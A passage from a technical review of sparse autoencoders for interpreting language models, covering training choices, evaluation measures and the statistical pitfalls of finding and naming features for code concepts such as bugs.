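| ReLU with L1 penalty | also lower every activation by 0.8 | 2, 1.28 | 1, 0.64 |
| TopK | keep the 2 largest per token | 2, 0 | 2, 0.64 |
| BatchTopK | keep the 3 largest across both tokens | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| JumpReLU | keep activations above 0.9 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |

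Cunningham and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the activations, multiplied by a coefficient λ, to the loss. This removes weak activations but also shrinks the strong ones. If a feature at right angles to the others has a true strength of 1.5 and λ is 0.4, its part of the loss at activation a is (1.5 − a)² + 0.4a, which is lowest at a = 1.3. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage of up to about 25% on a model with 70 million parameters.

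One advantage of the L1 penalty is that, when several combinations of features rebuild a hidden state equally well, it favours the one with the smallest total activation. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 several times from different random starting points. All of the 50 most important features had a close match in the other runs with an L1 penalty, compared with only 5.5% with TopK.

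**TopK** keeps the k largest activations, so the researcher sets the number of active features directly and no activation shrinks. However, every token gets the same number of features, whether it is a closing bracket or a name with several roles, and a feature can drop out just because others are stronger. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used TopK for training, then switched to a fixed threshold that lets k features through on average.

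**BatchTopK.** In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) applied the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. At the same average number of active features, this reconstructed hidden states of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did. However, during training, whether a feature stays active on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch.

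A **JumpReLU** autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature. Activations above the threshold keep their full size, and the penalty counts the active features instead of summing their activations. The count changes in jumps, so it gives no gradient for adjusting the thresholds, and researchers must approximate one. Finding the λ that yields a desired number of active features also takes several training runs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) avoids these repeated runs with a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the number of active features and a target.

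These differences affect reconstruction more than interpretability. Lieberum and colleagues cite a study in which human raters found the features of JumpReLU and TopK SAEs about equally easy to interpret.

### Choosing the layer, the size and the number of active features

An SAE describes one place in one layer. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention and of the MLP, for every layer of two Gemma 2 models. This took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, so most researchers use public SAEs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that residual-stream SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B preserved the model's predictions well in the first two layers, much worse just after them, and gradually better from layer 5 on. A feature may therefore be missing because the SAE at that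 layer is poor.

The next choice is the number of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* uses Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 features per layer, about seven times the 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state. A common size for GPT-2 Small is 24,576 features, or 32 times its 768 dimensions. For the newer Gemma 3 dictionaries, Google's download page *gemma scope 2 4b it* recommends about 64,000 or 256,000 features, with 30 to 60 active per token.

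A larger dictionary rebuilds hidden states better with the same number of active features, but it may do so by splitting concepts across features. Suppose the SAE in the example gains a fourth feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8). Token A's hidden state, (1.5, 2), is exactly 2.5 times this direction, so one active feature can now replace two, which lowers any penalty on the number of active features. The new feature means "loop variable that is returned". The "loop variable" feature is now inactive on token A, even though `x` is still a loop variable.

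Lieberum and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which a feature of a small SAE seems to break up into several specialized ones in a larger SAE. The number of features for "loop" therefore depends partly on the SAE's size, so it is poor evidence of how many loop concepts the model has. Lieberum and colleagues say it is unclear whether feature splitting makes SAEs more or less useful. To help researchers study it, they released SAEs for the same layer in six sizes, from 16,384 to 524,288 features.

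### Features that never activate, or activate too often

Some features, called dead features, stop activating during training. If a feature's input to the ReLU is negative on every token, small changes to its weights have no effect on the output, so gradient descent does not change them. In Chaudhry and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, 80% to 88% of the 131,072 features were dead, making the SAEs in effect much smaller than their stated size.

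That figure overstates the usual problem, because Chaudhry and colleagues left out the extra loss term that normally accompanies TopK and gives unused features a small training signal. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) used such a term and reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all its SAEs. He, Shu and colleagues also left it out, but they started with a limit of 4,096 active features, the number of dimensions in the hidden state, and lowered it to k over the first 10% of training. They report that dead features were rarely a problem.

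Other features are active on a large share of tokens, which makes them hard to connect with a specific concept. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on these features and eliminated all those active on more than 10% of tokens.

### Why the training text matters for code

The loss is an average over tokens, so features for common concepts reduce it most. Suppose leaving out a concept adds 4 to the squared error of every token where it occurs. If the concept occurs on one token in 10, the average loss rises by 0.4. If it occurs on one in 20,000, the average loss rises by only 0.0002. With a limited number of features, training will favour the first concept. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, saw this bias in synthetic data, where SAEs mainly recovered the most frequent concepts.

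How often a concept occurs depends on the training text. Suppose a code concept, such as a variable that holds the latest value, occurs on one code token in 1,000. In a mixture with 5% code, that is one token in 20,000. If the training text were all code, the concept would be 20 times as common, and the dictionary would not also have to represent the subjects of ordinary prose. The training text is therefore probably the most important choice for anyone studying code, and the people who trained a public dictionary have already made that choice.

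| Dictionaries | Models | Features per SAE | Training text | Code in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | 16,384 to about 1 million | same mixture as Gemma 1's pretraining text | some; the text is not public |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | about 16,000 to 1 million | same mixture as Gemma 3's pretraining text | some; the text is not public |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 or 128,000 | SlimPajama, a public collection | GitHub code, about 5% |
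| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 32,000 to 128,000 | the company's own pretraining data | the text is not public |
| He, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 16,000 or 65,000 for the 1.7B model | FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages | whatever those pages contain |

Llama Scope's training data is the easiest to assess, because He, Shu and colleagues sampled SlimPajama in its original proportions, including its GitHub and Stack Exchange parts. Outsiders know only the broad categories of data used to train the Gemma SAEs. *CaLLM* (2026), a study of how to keep updating a trained model, describes Gemma 3's pretraining data as web documents, code, mathematics and images, and notes that Google has not released it. For the instruction-tuned models, McDougall and colleagues trained the SAEs further on the models' replies to prompts from two public chat datasets.

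None of these five sets comes from code alone, and there is some evidence that a mismatch between the training text and the text being studied could matter. When Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on different kinds of text, inserting the reconstructions harmed the model's predictions least on formulaic mathematics and most on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect the multilingual text fared worst because the SAEs were trained mostly on English.

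Lieberum and colleagues also applied SAEs trained on a base model to the replies of its instruction-tuned version. The base-model SAEs harmed predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on the tuned model did, but they explained less variance. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that the base-model SAEs lack some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. Similarly, a general SAE could preserve predictions on code but lack a feature for a rare programming concept.

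Training an SAE on code takes little compute, at least for a single layer. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features or more on 500 million tokens of web text in about 12 hours each on one graphics processor. A researcher could isolate the effect of the training text by training one SAE on mixed text and another on code, keeping everything else the same, and comparing them on code that neither has processed. A large gap would mean that failing to find a code concept in a general dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

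### Explained variance

Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error from always guessing the average hidden state:

```
explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean‖²)
```

A value of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than always returning the mean hidden state. He, Shu and colleagues instead divide by the squared length of x without subtracting the mean, which can give much higher values. Suppose two hidden states are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and an SAE returns (10, 0) for both. This loses everything that distinguishes them, so the formula above gives 0, but their formula gives 1 − 1/101, or about 99%.

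Explained variance can be high even when an SAE makes large errors, including when it is calculated with the standard formula. In many models, a few tokens, often the first in a text, have extremely large values in a few dimensions. Most of the variance then lies along a single direction, and an SAE can score well by reconstructing that direction alone. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. That direction holds about 99.9% of the variance in this model, so missing a third of the rest barely affects the total.

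Dropping the first token solves the problem for some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the main direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. For Gemma Scope 2, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained share outside the main direction was about 2.1 times the overall figure, so an SAE reported to miss 10% would miss about 21% of what lies outside that direction. They suggest removing the main direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this reduced the harm to predictions by up to 44%.

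Explained variance also doesn't show which concepts are missing. If all the variable roles in a program account for 1% of the variance, an SAE could leave them out and still explain the other 99%.

### The loss after inserting the reconstruction

The other routine measure is how much the language model's next-token loss rises when researchers replace the hidden states at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions. This gives more weight to errors that later layers respond to. Lieberum and colleagues found a larger increase for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on attention or MLP outputs, although explained variance was similar. Since all later layers read the residual stream, even a small error there can raise the loss more, so the measure is best for comparing SAEs trained at the same point in the model.

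Many papers convert the increase in loss into "loss recovered", where 100% means that the model predicts as well as before and 0% means that it does as badly as with the hidden states removed. Suppose the model's normal loss is 2.0, removing the hidden states raises it to 12.0, and inserting the reconstruction gives 2.2. The loss recovered is (12.0 − 2.2) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 98%, even though the loss is 10% higher than normal. Almost any reasonable SAE gets a high score because removing the hidden states raises the loss so much.

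Explained variance and recovered loss can differ widely. *When Safety Speaks a Language*, a 2026 study of safety features in several languages, reports SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B that explained 77.6% of the variance on average and recovered 98.3% of the loss. The missing variance may matter little for the next token, or the loss measure may be too lenient to reflect its absence.

Loss recovered also differs little between short and long training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for Qwen3-8B with about 86 active features recovered 98.4% of the loss after 5 million training tokens and 98.9% after 500 million.

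Averages over mixed text can also hide poor results on code. If inserting the reconstructions raises the loss by 0.1 on prose and 0.5 on code, and 5% of the tokens are code, the average increase is only 0.12. Measuring both quantities on code alone avoids this problem. Even on code alone, a small increase in loss shows only that the features together preserve the information the model uses to predict the next token, not that any single feature corresponds to a concept a programmer would recognize.

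## Finding the features that respond to a code concept

A trained SAE has thousands of unnamed features. To find one that responds to a code concept, such as "this variable accumulates values" or "this program has a bug", a researcher uses labelled code to search all the features, names the best candidates and tests those names.

### From labelled code to a ranked list

Tahimic and Cheng, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features connected with whether the smallest Gemma 2 model would solve a Python exercise. Their search had five steps:

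1. Label the examples. They used half of the roughly 1,000 exercises in MBPP, labelled by whether the model's solution passed the tests.
2. Run every example through the model and store one hidden state per layer. They read at the last token of the prompt.
3. Encode each hidden state with the SAE for its layer, which gives 16,384 activations, most of them zero.
4. Drop features that are often active on general text. They removed those active on more than 2% of a 10,000-document sample of the Pile, a mixed public collection.
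5. Rank the remaining features by how differently they respond to the two groups.

If the concept has no fixed position, the researcher has to combine a feature's activations across many tokens. Using only the largest activation is unstable. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) averaged the three largest in each text.

The filter in step 4 mostly removes features for things like punctuation and common words, but it can also remove features for code, because the Pile contains code. If 8% of the sample is code, a feature that is active on a third of all code tokens is active on 2.7% of the sample, and the filter drops it.

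A search can also fail because the SAE never learned the concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had about a 50% chance of having a feature if it occurred once every N tokens, where N is the number of live features in the dictionary. If the same held for code, a dictionary of 16,384 features would probably miss many concepts rarer than one token in 16,000. *SAGE* (2026), a study of vulnerability detection, makes a similar argument about security flaws, whose traces in the hidden states are weak as well as rare.

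### Three ways to rank

Let *a* be a feature's activation on an example, and let "yes" and "no" be the two groups. The usual statistics are:

```
mean difference:   m = mean of a (yes) − mean of a (no)
t-statistic:       t = m / √(variance(yes)/n(yes) + variance(no)/n(no))
separation score:  s = share of yes with a > 0 − share of no with a > 0
```

The table applies them to three invented features, each with four examples per group.

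| Feature | Activations, yes | Activations, no | Mean difference | t | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 7, 6 | 3, 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 5.2 | 0 |
| B | 2, 0, 9, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 40, 0, 10, 30 | 30, 0, 0, 26 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The mean difference ranks C first only because C's activations are large. The t-statistic divides that difference by the noise and ranks A first, since A is always active but reliably stronger on the yes examples. It suits a graded property, where the strength of the activation carries the information. The separation score doesn't depend on strength and ranks B first, since B behaves like a switch that is off for every no example. Tahimic and Cheng therefore used the t-statistic to choose features for predicting correctness and the separation score to choose features for steering.

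As printed, their formula for the t-statistic takes the mean and variance over non-zero activations only, but divides the variance by the total number of examples. For a feature active on one example in nine, this makes the estimated standard error three times too small and t three times too large.

All three statistics measure when a feature is active, but that activity may have little effect on the model's output. Templeton and colleagues therefore also ranked features by attribution, which estimates how much switching a feature off would change the output. It multiplies the feature's activation by the dot product of its direction with the gradient of the output score. In a prompt that asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the ten features whose removal changed the output most included eight of the ten with the highest attribution, but only three of the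 ten most active. They describe this example as somewhat cherry-picked.

### What a wide search costs

Searching 26 layers of 16,384 features each takes 425,984 tests. If the tests were independent and no feature were related to the label, a t-statistic would still exceed 4.6 about twice in a million tests, so one search would produce about one such value. To keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, the cut-off has to rise to about 5.2.

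Tahimic and Cheng's top features scored 5.09 for correct code and 5.68 for incorrect code. The first score is borderline and the second is better, but the oddity in the formula may have raised both. The best separation scores were 0.22 and 0.20. If the model solved 150 of 500 exercises, a feature that fires on a random half of them would typically have a separation score about 0.05 away from zero. Among 3,000 such features, the highest score would be about 0.17.

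These calculations are rough because features in neighbouring layers respond to much the same things, which lowers the largest value that noise produces, and because rarely active features can have more extreme t-statistics than the normal distribution predicts. A permutation test avoids both problems. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole search, records the largest statistic, and does this at least a hundred times. If the top feature in the original search really responds to the concept, its statistic should be larger than nearly all of those recorded from the shuffled labels.

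Whatever the cut-off, researchers need to confirm the top-scoring feature on examples not used in the search, just as they do for a probe's best layer. If they test ten candidates on fresh data, requiring a t-statistic of at least 2.6 keeps the chance of a false confirmation below 5%. Tahimic and Cheng's two predictors had AUROCs of only about 0.6 on held-out exercises.

Other methods accept some false finds but limit their share. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, test every feature with a rank-sum test, which compares the ranks of the activations rather than their sizes. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which accepts the features with the *k* smallest p-values, where *k* is the largest number for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most *k*/*m* times the tolerated share of false finds,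 and *m* is the number of tests. With 425,984 tests and a tolerated share of 10%, a feature that passes alone needs a p-value below about 0.0000002, but if a hundred features pass together, each needs only a p-value below about 0.00002. They also drop features with small effects, since with enough examples even a negligible difference becomes statistically significant. Their features for coding were clearly more active on Python prompts than on random text, but this easy contrast finds features that respond to code in general rather than to a particular property of the code.

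*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) pairs each feature with a decoy, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but no link to the label. A classifier trained on both should give a useful feature more weight than its decoy. On film reviews labelled by sentiment, with a 70-million-parameter model, the method selected 129 of 512 features at a target false discovery rate (the expected share of selected features that are false) of 10%.

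Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations is too strong. The test measures whether a feature adds something the other features do not, so it can reject one of two features that both respond to sentiment. The method also has to start from a short list, here the 512 features with the highest average activation, and a feature for a rare code concept would be unlikely to be on that list.

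### From a feature number to a name

A search identifies its top feature only by a number, such as feature 5441 in layer 19. To name the feature, researchers usually run a large amount of text through the model, collect the snippets on which the feature is most active, and ask a person or a language model what the snippets have in common.

In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) generated descriptions for 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open model. They gave GPT-5 mini the 16 strongest contexts for each feature, with double angle brackets around the token where the feature was active. Some descriptions are specific, such as one for type and declaration tokens in C++ graphics code. Another is a list of file extensions, the keyword `compile`, the M in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". At least three descriptions mention the added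 brackets as if they were part of the original text.

A description that fits a feature's strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones, which are far more numerous. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, argues that when the best-known feature in that work, named after the Golden Gate Bridge, is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had measured this effect by having a language model grade how well the text fitted the feature's name for about 1,000 activations of each of four features, at all strengths. The strong activations fitted well, and the fit got worse as activations weakened. They argue that strong activations influence the model most, but a feature's name should still come with the activation level above which it holds.

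A feature can also be named from its weights. The dot product of its direction with each token's output vector shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. Tahimic and Cheng's predictor of incorrect code, for example, promotes `none` and `None`, along with some unrelated foreign words. Comparing the encoder weights with the tokens' input vectors likewise shows which tokens activate the feature.

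Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how often the tokens a feature promotes form a coherent group, such as spellings of one word. Across the layers of two Gemma 2 models, 24% to 26% of features passed their criteria, though the exact share depends on cut-offs they set by inspection. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early features passed, compared with more than half in the last layer, so a researcher can learn little about an early feature in that model from its promoted tokens. When a feature passed, removing it usually changed the score of its top token far more than removing a comparable feature did.

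### Automatic names that go beyond the strongest examples

Recent methods try to test a feature's description before accepting it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, measures the activations, and revises the description for up to four rounds. It then ranks all versions on seven measures. A revised description ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

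This is weaker evidence than it seems. With four revisions and one original, a revision would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good and ranked at random. The individual cases are more persuasive. The original description of one feature was "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting, but the revisions showed that it responded to informal French.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes features without using example texts. It fine-tunes a language model to describe a feature when the feature's direction is added to the model's hidden states. The output agreed with an existing description for 52% of test features with a 27-billion-parameter model and an SAE at layer 16, and for 5.5% with a 1-billion-parameter model at layer 22. The existing descriptions came from top-activating texts, and Meng and colleagues had discarded the poor ones,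 so the scores measure agreement with the older method on features that method describes well.

AI agents can also run the whole search. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, ten agents received a concept, wrote their own contrasting texts, and picked one feature out of 131,072. The concepts were languages, document formats and specialist subjects, not code. The best agent's features separated texts with the concept from texts without it at an AUROC of about 0.96, compared with 0.99 for features chosen by experts. For steering the model towards the concept, the best agent's features scored 31 out of 100 and the experts' features scored 58. Tan and colleagues report that agents often misread their own measurements and struggled to separate a concept from its usual format.

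### Testing a name against the usual spelling

A feature for a concept is especially hard to distinguish from a feature for a token in code, where a concept often has a standard spelling. If a feature seems to mean "accumulates values", its strongest examples will be full of `+=`, and a feature for the token `+=` would have the same examples.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests whether features that seem to respond to reasoning are responding to particular tokens instead. It inserts the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contains no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this made between 45% and 90% of the features significantly more active.

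A feature named for a code concept should be tested on text that has the usual spelling without the concept, and on code that has the concept without that spelling. A feature named "accumulation" should be inactive on `total += x` inside a comment or a quoted string, where nothing accumulates, and active on `total = sum(items)` or on a recursive function that adds the first item to the sum of the rest. In practice many features will respond to some examples of each kind, and should then get a narrower name, such as "accumulation written as an augmented assignment".

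### The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known code feature comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which dates from May 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature of the smallest SAE was active on a Python function that adds `left` and `rihgt`, from the misspelled name onwards. They then varied the text:

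| Text | Misspelling? | Error in code? | Feature active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `left + rihgt` in Python, C and Scheme | yes | yes | yes |
| Walking directions in English with "turn rihgt" | yes | no | no |
| `1 / 0` | no | yes | yes |
| A function that repeats a message, called with −1 | no | yes | yes |

The feature passed this two-way test. In the training text, it was also active on array overflows, on adding a string to an integer, and on programs that exit with an error code. It would be useful to test a program that spells the name `rihgt` everywhere and therefore runs correctly.

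Templeton and colleagues tested whether the feature affects the output by clamping it, that is, holding its activation at a fixed value while the model runs. On correct code, clamping it to three times its maximum activation made the model write an error message for an error that did not exist. On the misspelled code, clamping it to minus five times its maximum made the model write 3, the result the function would have returned without the mistake. When the prompt also ended with the marker for a new line of input, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. They say this last result was sensitive to the details of the prompt.

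The printed examples are mostly console sessions, where an error message normally follows faulty code. The feature could therefore represent "an error message is coming" instead of "this code is wrong", and the first two clamping results fit either interpretation. The third result, the rewritten function, fits "this code is wrong" better, but it is the most fragile of the three.

A second feature responded to functions that add. It was active on the name `bar` when `bar` was defined to add its arguments, and inactive when `bar` multiplied them. It was also active when `bar` only called another function that added. When the feature was clamped to five times its maximum activation, the model said that a function returning `x * y` returns the sum, and gave 3 as the result for the arguments 1 and 2. This is better evidence than most that a feature can represent meaning, because misspellings play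 no role and the correct response depends on a definition several lines earlier.

Templeton and colleagues found a third feature, for unsafe code, by fitting a linear classifier to feature activations on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs. When they clamped this feature to five times its maximum activation, the model wrote a C program that allocated one byte too few for a string and never freed the memory.

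The researchers selected these cases by looking through a handful of prompts for features that interested them, and the text examples they show for each feature come from the 20 that activate it most strongly. They say they have not established that the code-error feature covers all errors, and they suspect that many other features respond to different kinds. The code-error feature was also the only clear case they had found of a code feature that works across distant languages. The features for basic syntax carried over from Python to Java to some degree, but not to Haskell. The paper shows that such features exist in a large model, but it doesn't estimate how many code concepts have one. Outsiders cannot search the model for more because it is closed.

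### Detecting bugs in Java functions

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, turned the search into a bug detector. They used public SAEs for GPT-2 Small and the smallest Gemma 2 model, and three sets of Java functions, each in a buggy and a patched version. For every feature they computed the average absolute difference between the two versions:

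```
Δ = average over pairs of |activation(buggy) − activation(patched)|
```

They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the features with the largest Δ to classify functions as buggy or patched.

| Dataset | Bugs | Best F1 | Model behind it | F1 for always answering "buggy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 90 | 0.89 | Gemma 2 | 0.67 |
| Defects4J | 488 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small | 0.67 |
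| HumanEval, with inserted bugs | 162 | 0.67 | Gemma 2 | 0.67 |

Half of the functions in each set are buggy, so always answering "buggy" gives an F1 of 0.67. The best F1 on HumanEval does not exceed that.

The 0.89 comes from a very small test set. A fifth of 90 bugs is 18, so the set had about 18 buggy and 18 patched functions. Finding 16 of the bugs with two false alarms gives 0.89, and one more mistake of each kind gives 0.83. Melo and colleagues also tried every layer and several numbers of features, but they describe no separate validation set. If they chose the best combination by its test score, the reported figure is too high.

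The ranking formula uses absolute values, so a feature that rises by 2 in half of the bugs and falls by 2 in the other half gets the same Δ as one that rises by 2 every time. It therefore gives high ranks to features that are sensitive to edits, whether or not the edit removes a bug. Features with large activations also tend to rank higher.

The paper describes a random 80/20 split of each dataset and doesn't mention keeping buggy and patched twins together, although its algorithm works through complete training pairs, which suggests that it did. If the split separated them, a classifier that relies on similar training examples would tend to give a test function its twin's label, which is always wrong. This would most affect one of the comparison methods, nearest neighbours on word counts, so the SAE features could look better than they are.

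The other baselines were a random forest on word counts and three encoder models fine-tuned on only about 144 functions from GitBug-Java. The most important missing baseline is a classifier trained on the pretrained model's raw hidden states. Without it, the results cannot show whether the SAE helped, hurt or made no difference.

Layer 0, the first layer, already supplied useful features. Melo and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemma's early layers encode the meaning of code compactly. But a hidden state after one layer mostly reflects the token itself and a little of its context, so the features could just as well be picking up surface differences, such as extra null checks in patched code. Melo and colleagues also warn that their features may reflect token statistics. In one of their examples, a function adds a slash to a database address even when no database name follows. A GPT-2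 feature is strongly active where the function joins the pieces of the address, but the patched version joins them too, so this activity does not show that the feature detects the mistake.

They also trained on one dataset, tested on another, and reported the relative change in F1. Performance usually held up about as well as that of the fine-tuned models, but there were some clear drops, such as GPT-2 Small's on HumanEval. The relative change is hard to interpret because a detector whose F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.67 would show a drop of only 25%, yet do no better than always answering "buggy". A detector that always gave that answer would appear to transfer perfectly.

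## Testing whether the features belong to the model

A feature can respond to a code concept and have a well-tested label, yet still be an artifact of the SAE. Training an SAE always divides hidden states into a fixed number of directions, whether or not the model uses those directions as separate units. Researchers have tested for such artifacts by training SAEs on synthetic data built from known directions, freezing parts of the SAE at random values, training SAEs on the hidden states of untrained models, and repeating the training from different random initializations.

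### Hiding known directions in artificial data

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial hidden states from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each hidden state by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and 20 active at a time, to match the data.

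A direction counts as recovered if some SAE feature has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The closest of 3,200 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.34.

When all the directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones), explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200.

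In a more realistic version, the most common direction occurred in about one hidden state in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. The most common 43% of directions make up about 99% of all occurrences, so an SAE can miss more than half the directions with almost no loss in reconstruction.

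Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active features for each token leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK also did best on a second artificial benchmark, in which concepts tend to occur together. But it did badly when Chaudhry and colleagues tested it on 1,024 strongly overlapping directions in 256 dimensions. More than 95% of its features died, though the researchers had again left out the extra loss term that normally prevents this.

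The artificial data may also be harder than real hidden states. It has 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, which is more crowded than the roughly 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions used by the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a Gemma 2 model. The test shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery, but its percentages may not apply to real models.

### Keeping parts of the autoencoder random

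For real hidden states, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values:

- With a frozen decoder, every feature keeps its random direction, and training adjusts only when the feature is active.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that detect each feature stay random, and training adjusts the thresholds and the directions.
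- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or higher.

The researchers scored the SAEs on three measures besides reconstruction. For interpretability, a language model described a feature from the texts that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate it. For sparse probing, the researchers picked the single feature that best matched a labelled concept, such as the programming language of a snippet, and trained a classifier on it. For editing, they transferred feature activations from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language, and the score averages its success on these two requirements.

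According to the paper's summary, the random baselines nearly match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), but these figures come from more than one baseline. The table gives the scores for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features at layer 12 of the smallest Gemma 2 model.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing |
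|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder comes close to the fully trained SAE on probing but not on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder comes close on editing but not on probing. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5 on editing, because it fails the first requirement and meets the second. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore close to no effect. At layer 19, even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.512, so the measure could hardly be used to distinguish good SAEs from bad ones there.

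The soft-frozen SAE can also learn a good deal, so its high editing score doesn't show that random directions are enough. A decoder direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By chance, the closest of 73,728 random directions in this space would have a similarity of only about 0.09 with a given direction.

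Across two models and two SAE types, the fully trained SAE was significantly better than the baselines on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the non-significant results are weak evidence that there is no difference.

The probing result is still a serious problem for using these scores as evidence, because if random directions reach 0.69, a score of 0.72 does little to show that training found the model's own units. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. But two SAEs with similar scores on a measure aren't necessarily equally good. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

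The same control would work for code. A researcher who finds a feature for "variable that accumulates values" can repeat the search, with the same labelled programs, on an SAE with a frozen decoder. Only the amount by which the original feature outperforms the best feature in the frozen SAE is evidence that training found something.

### Autoencoders for untrained models

An SAE can also learn features from an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of a similar size. They trained SAEs on the original and randomized models, automatically generated descriptions of 100 features from each SAE, and scored each description by how well it picked out the tokens on which its feature was active.

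For the largest model, feature descriptions scored about as well for the randomized versions as for the trained one. The gap was wider for the smallest model.

A further control gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. This helps explain the result, because in a randomized network a word still enters with the same vector every time, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. Features from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model included one for "trainers" and one for "papers". Such features are easy to describe, but they reflect the text and not anything the model has learned.

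Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. Entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 1.39 if it is spread equally over four. It rose in later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the randomized ones. Some of the trained model's features were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

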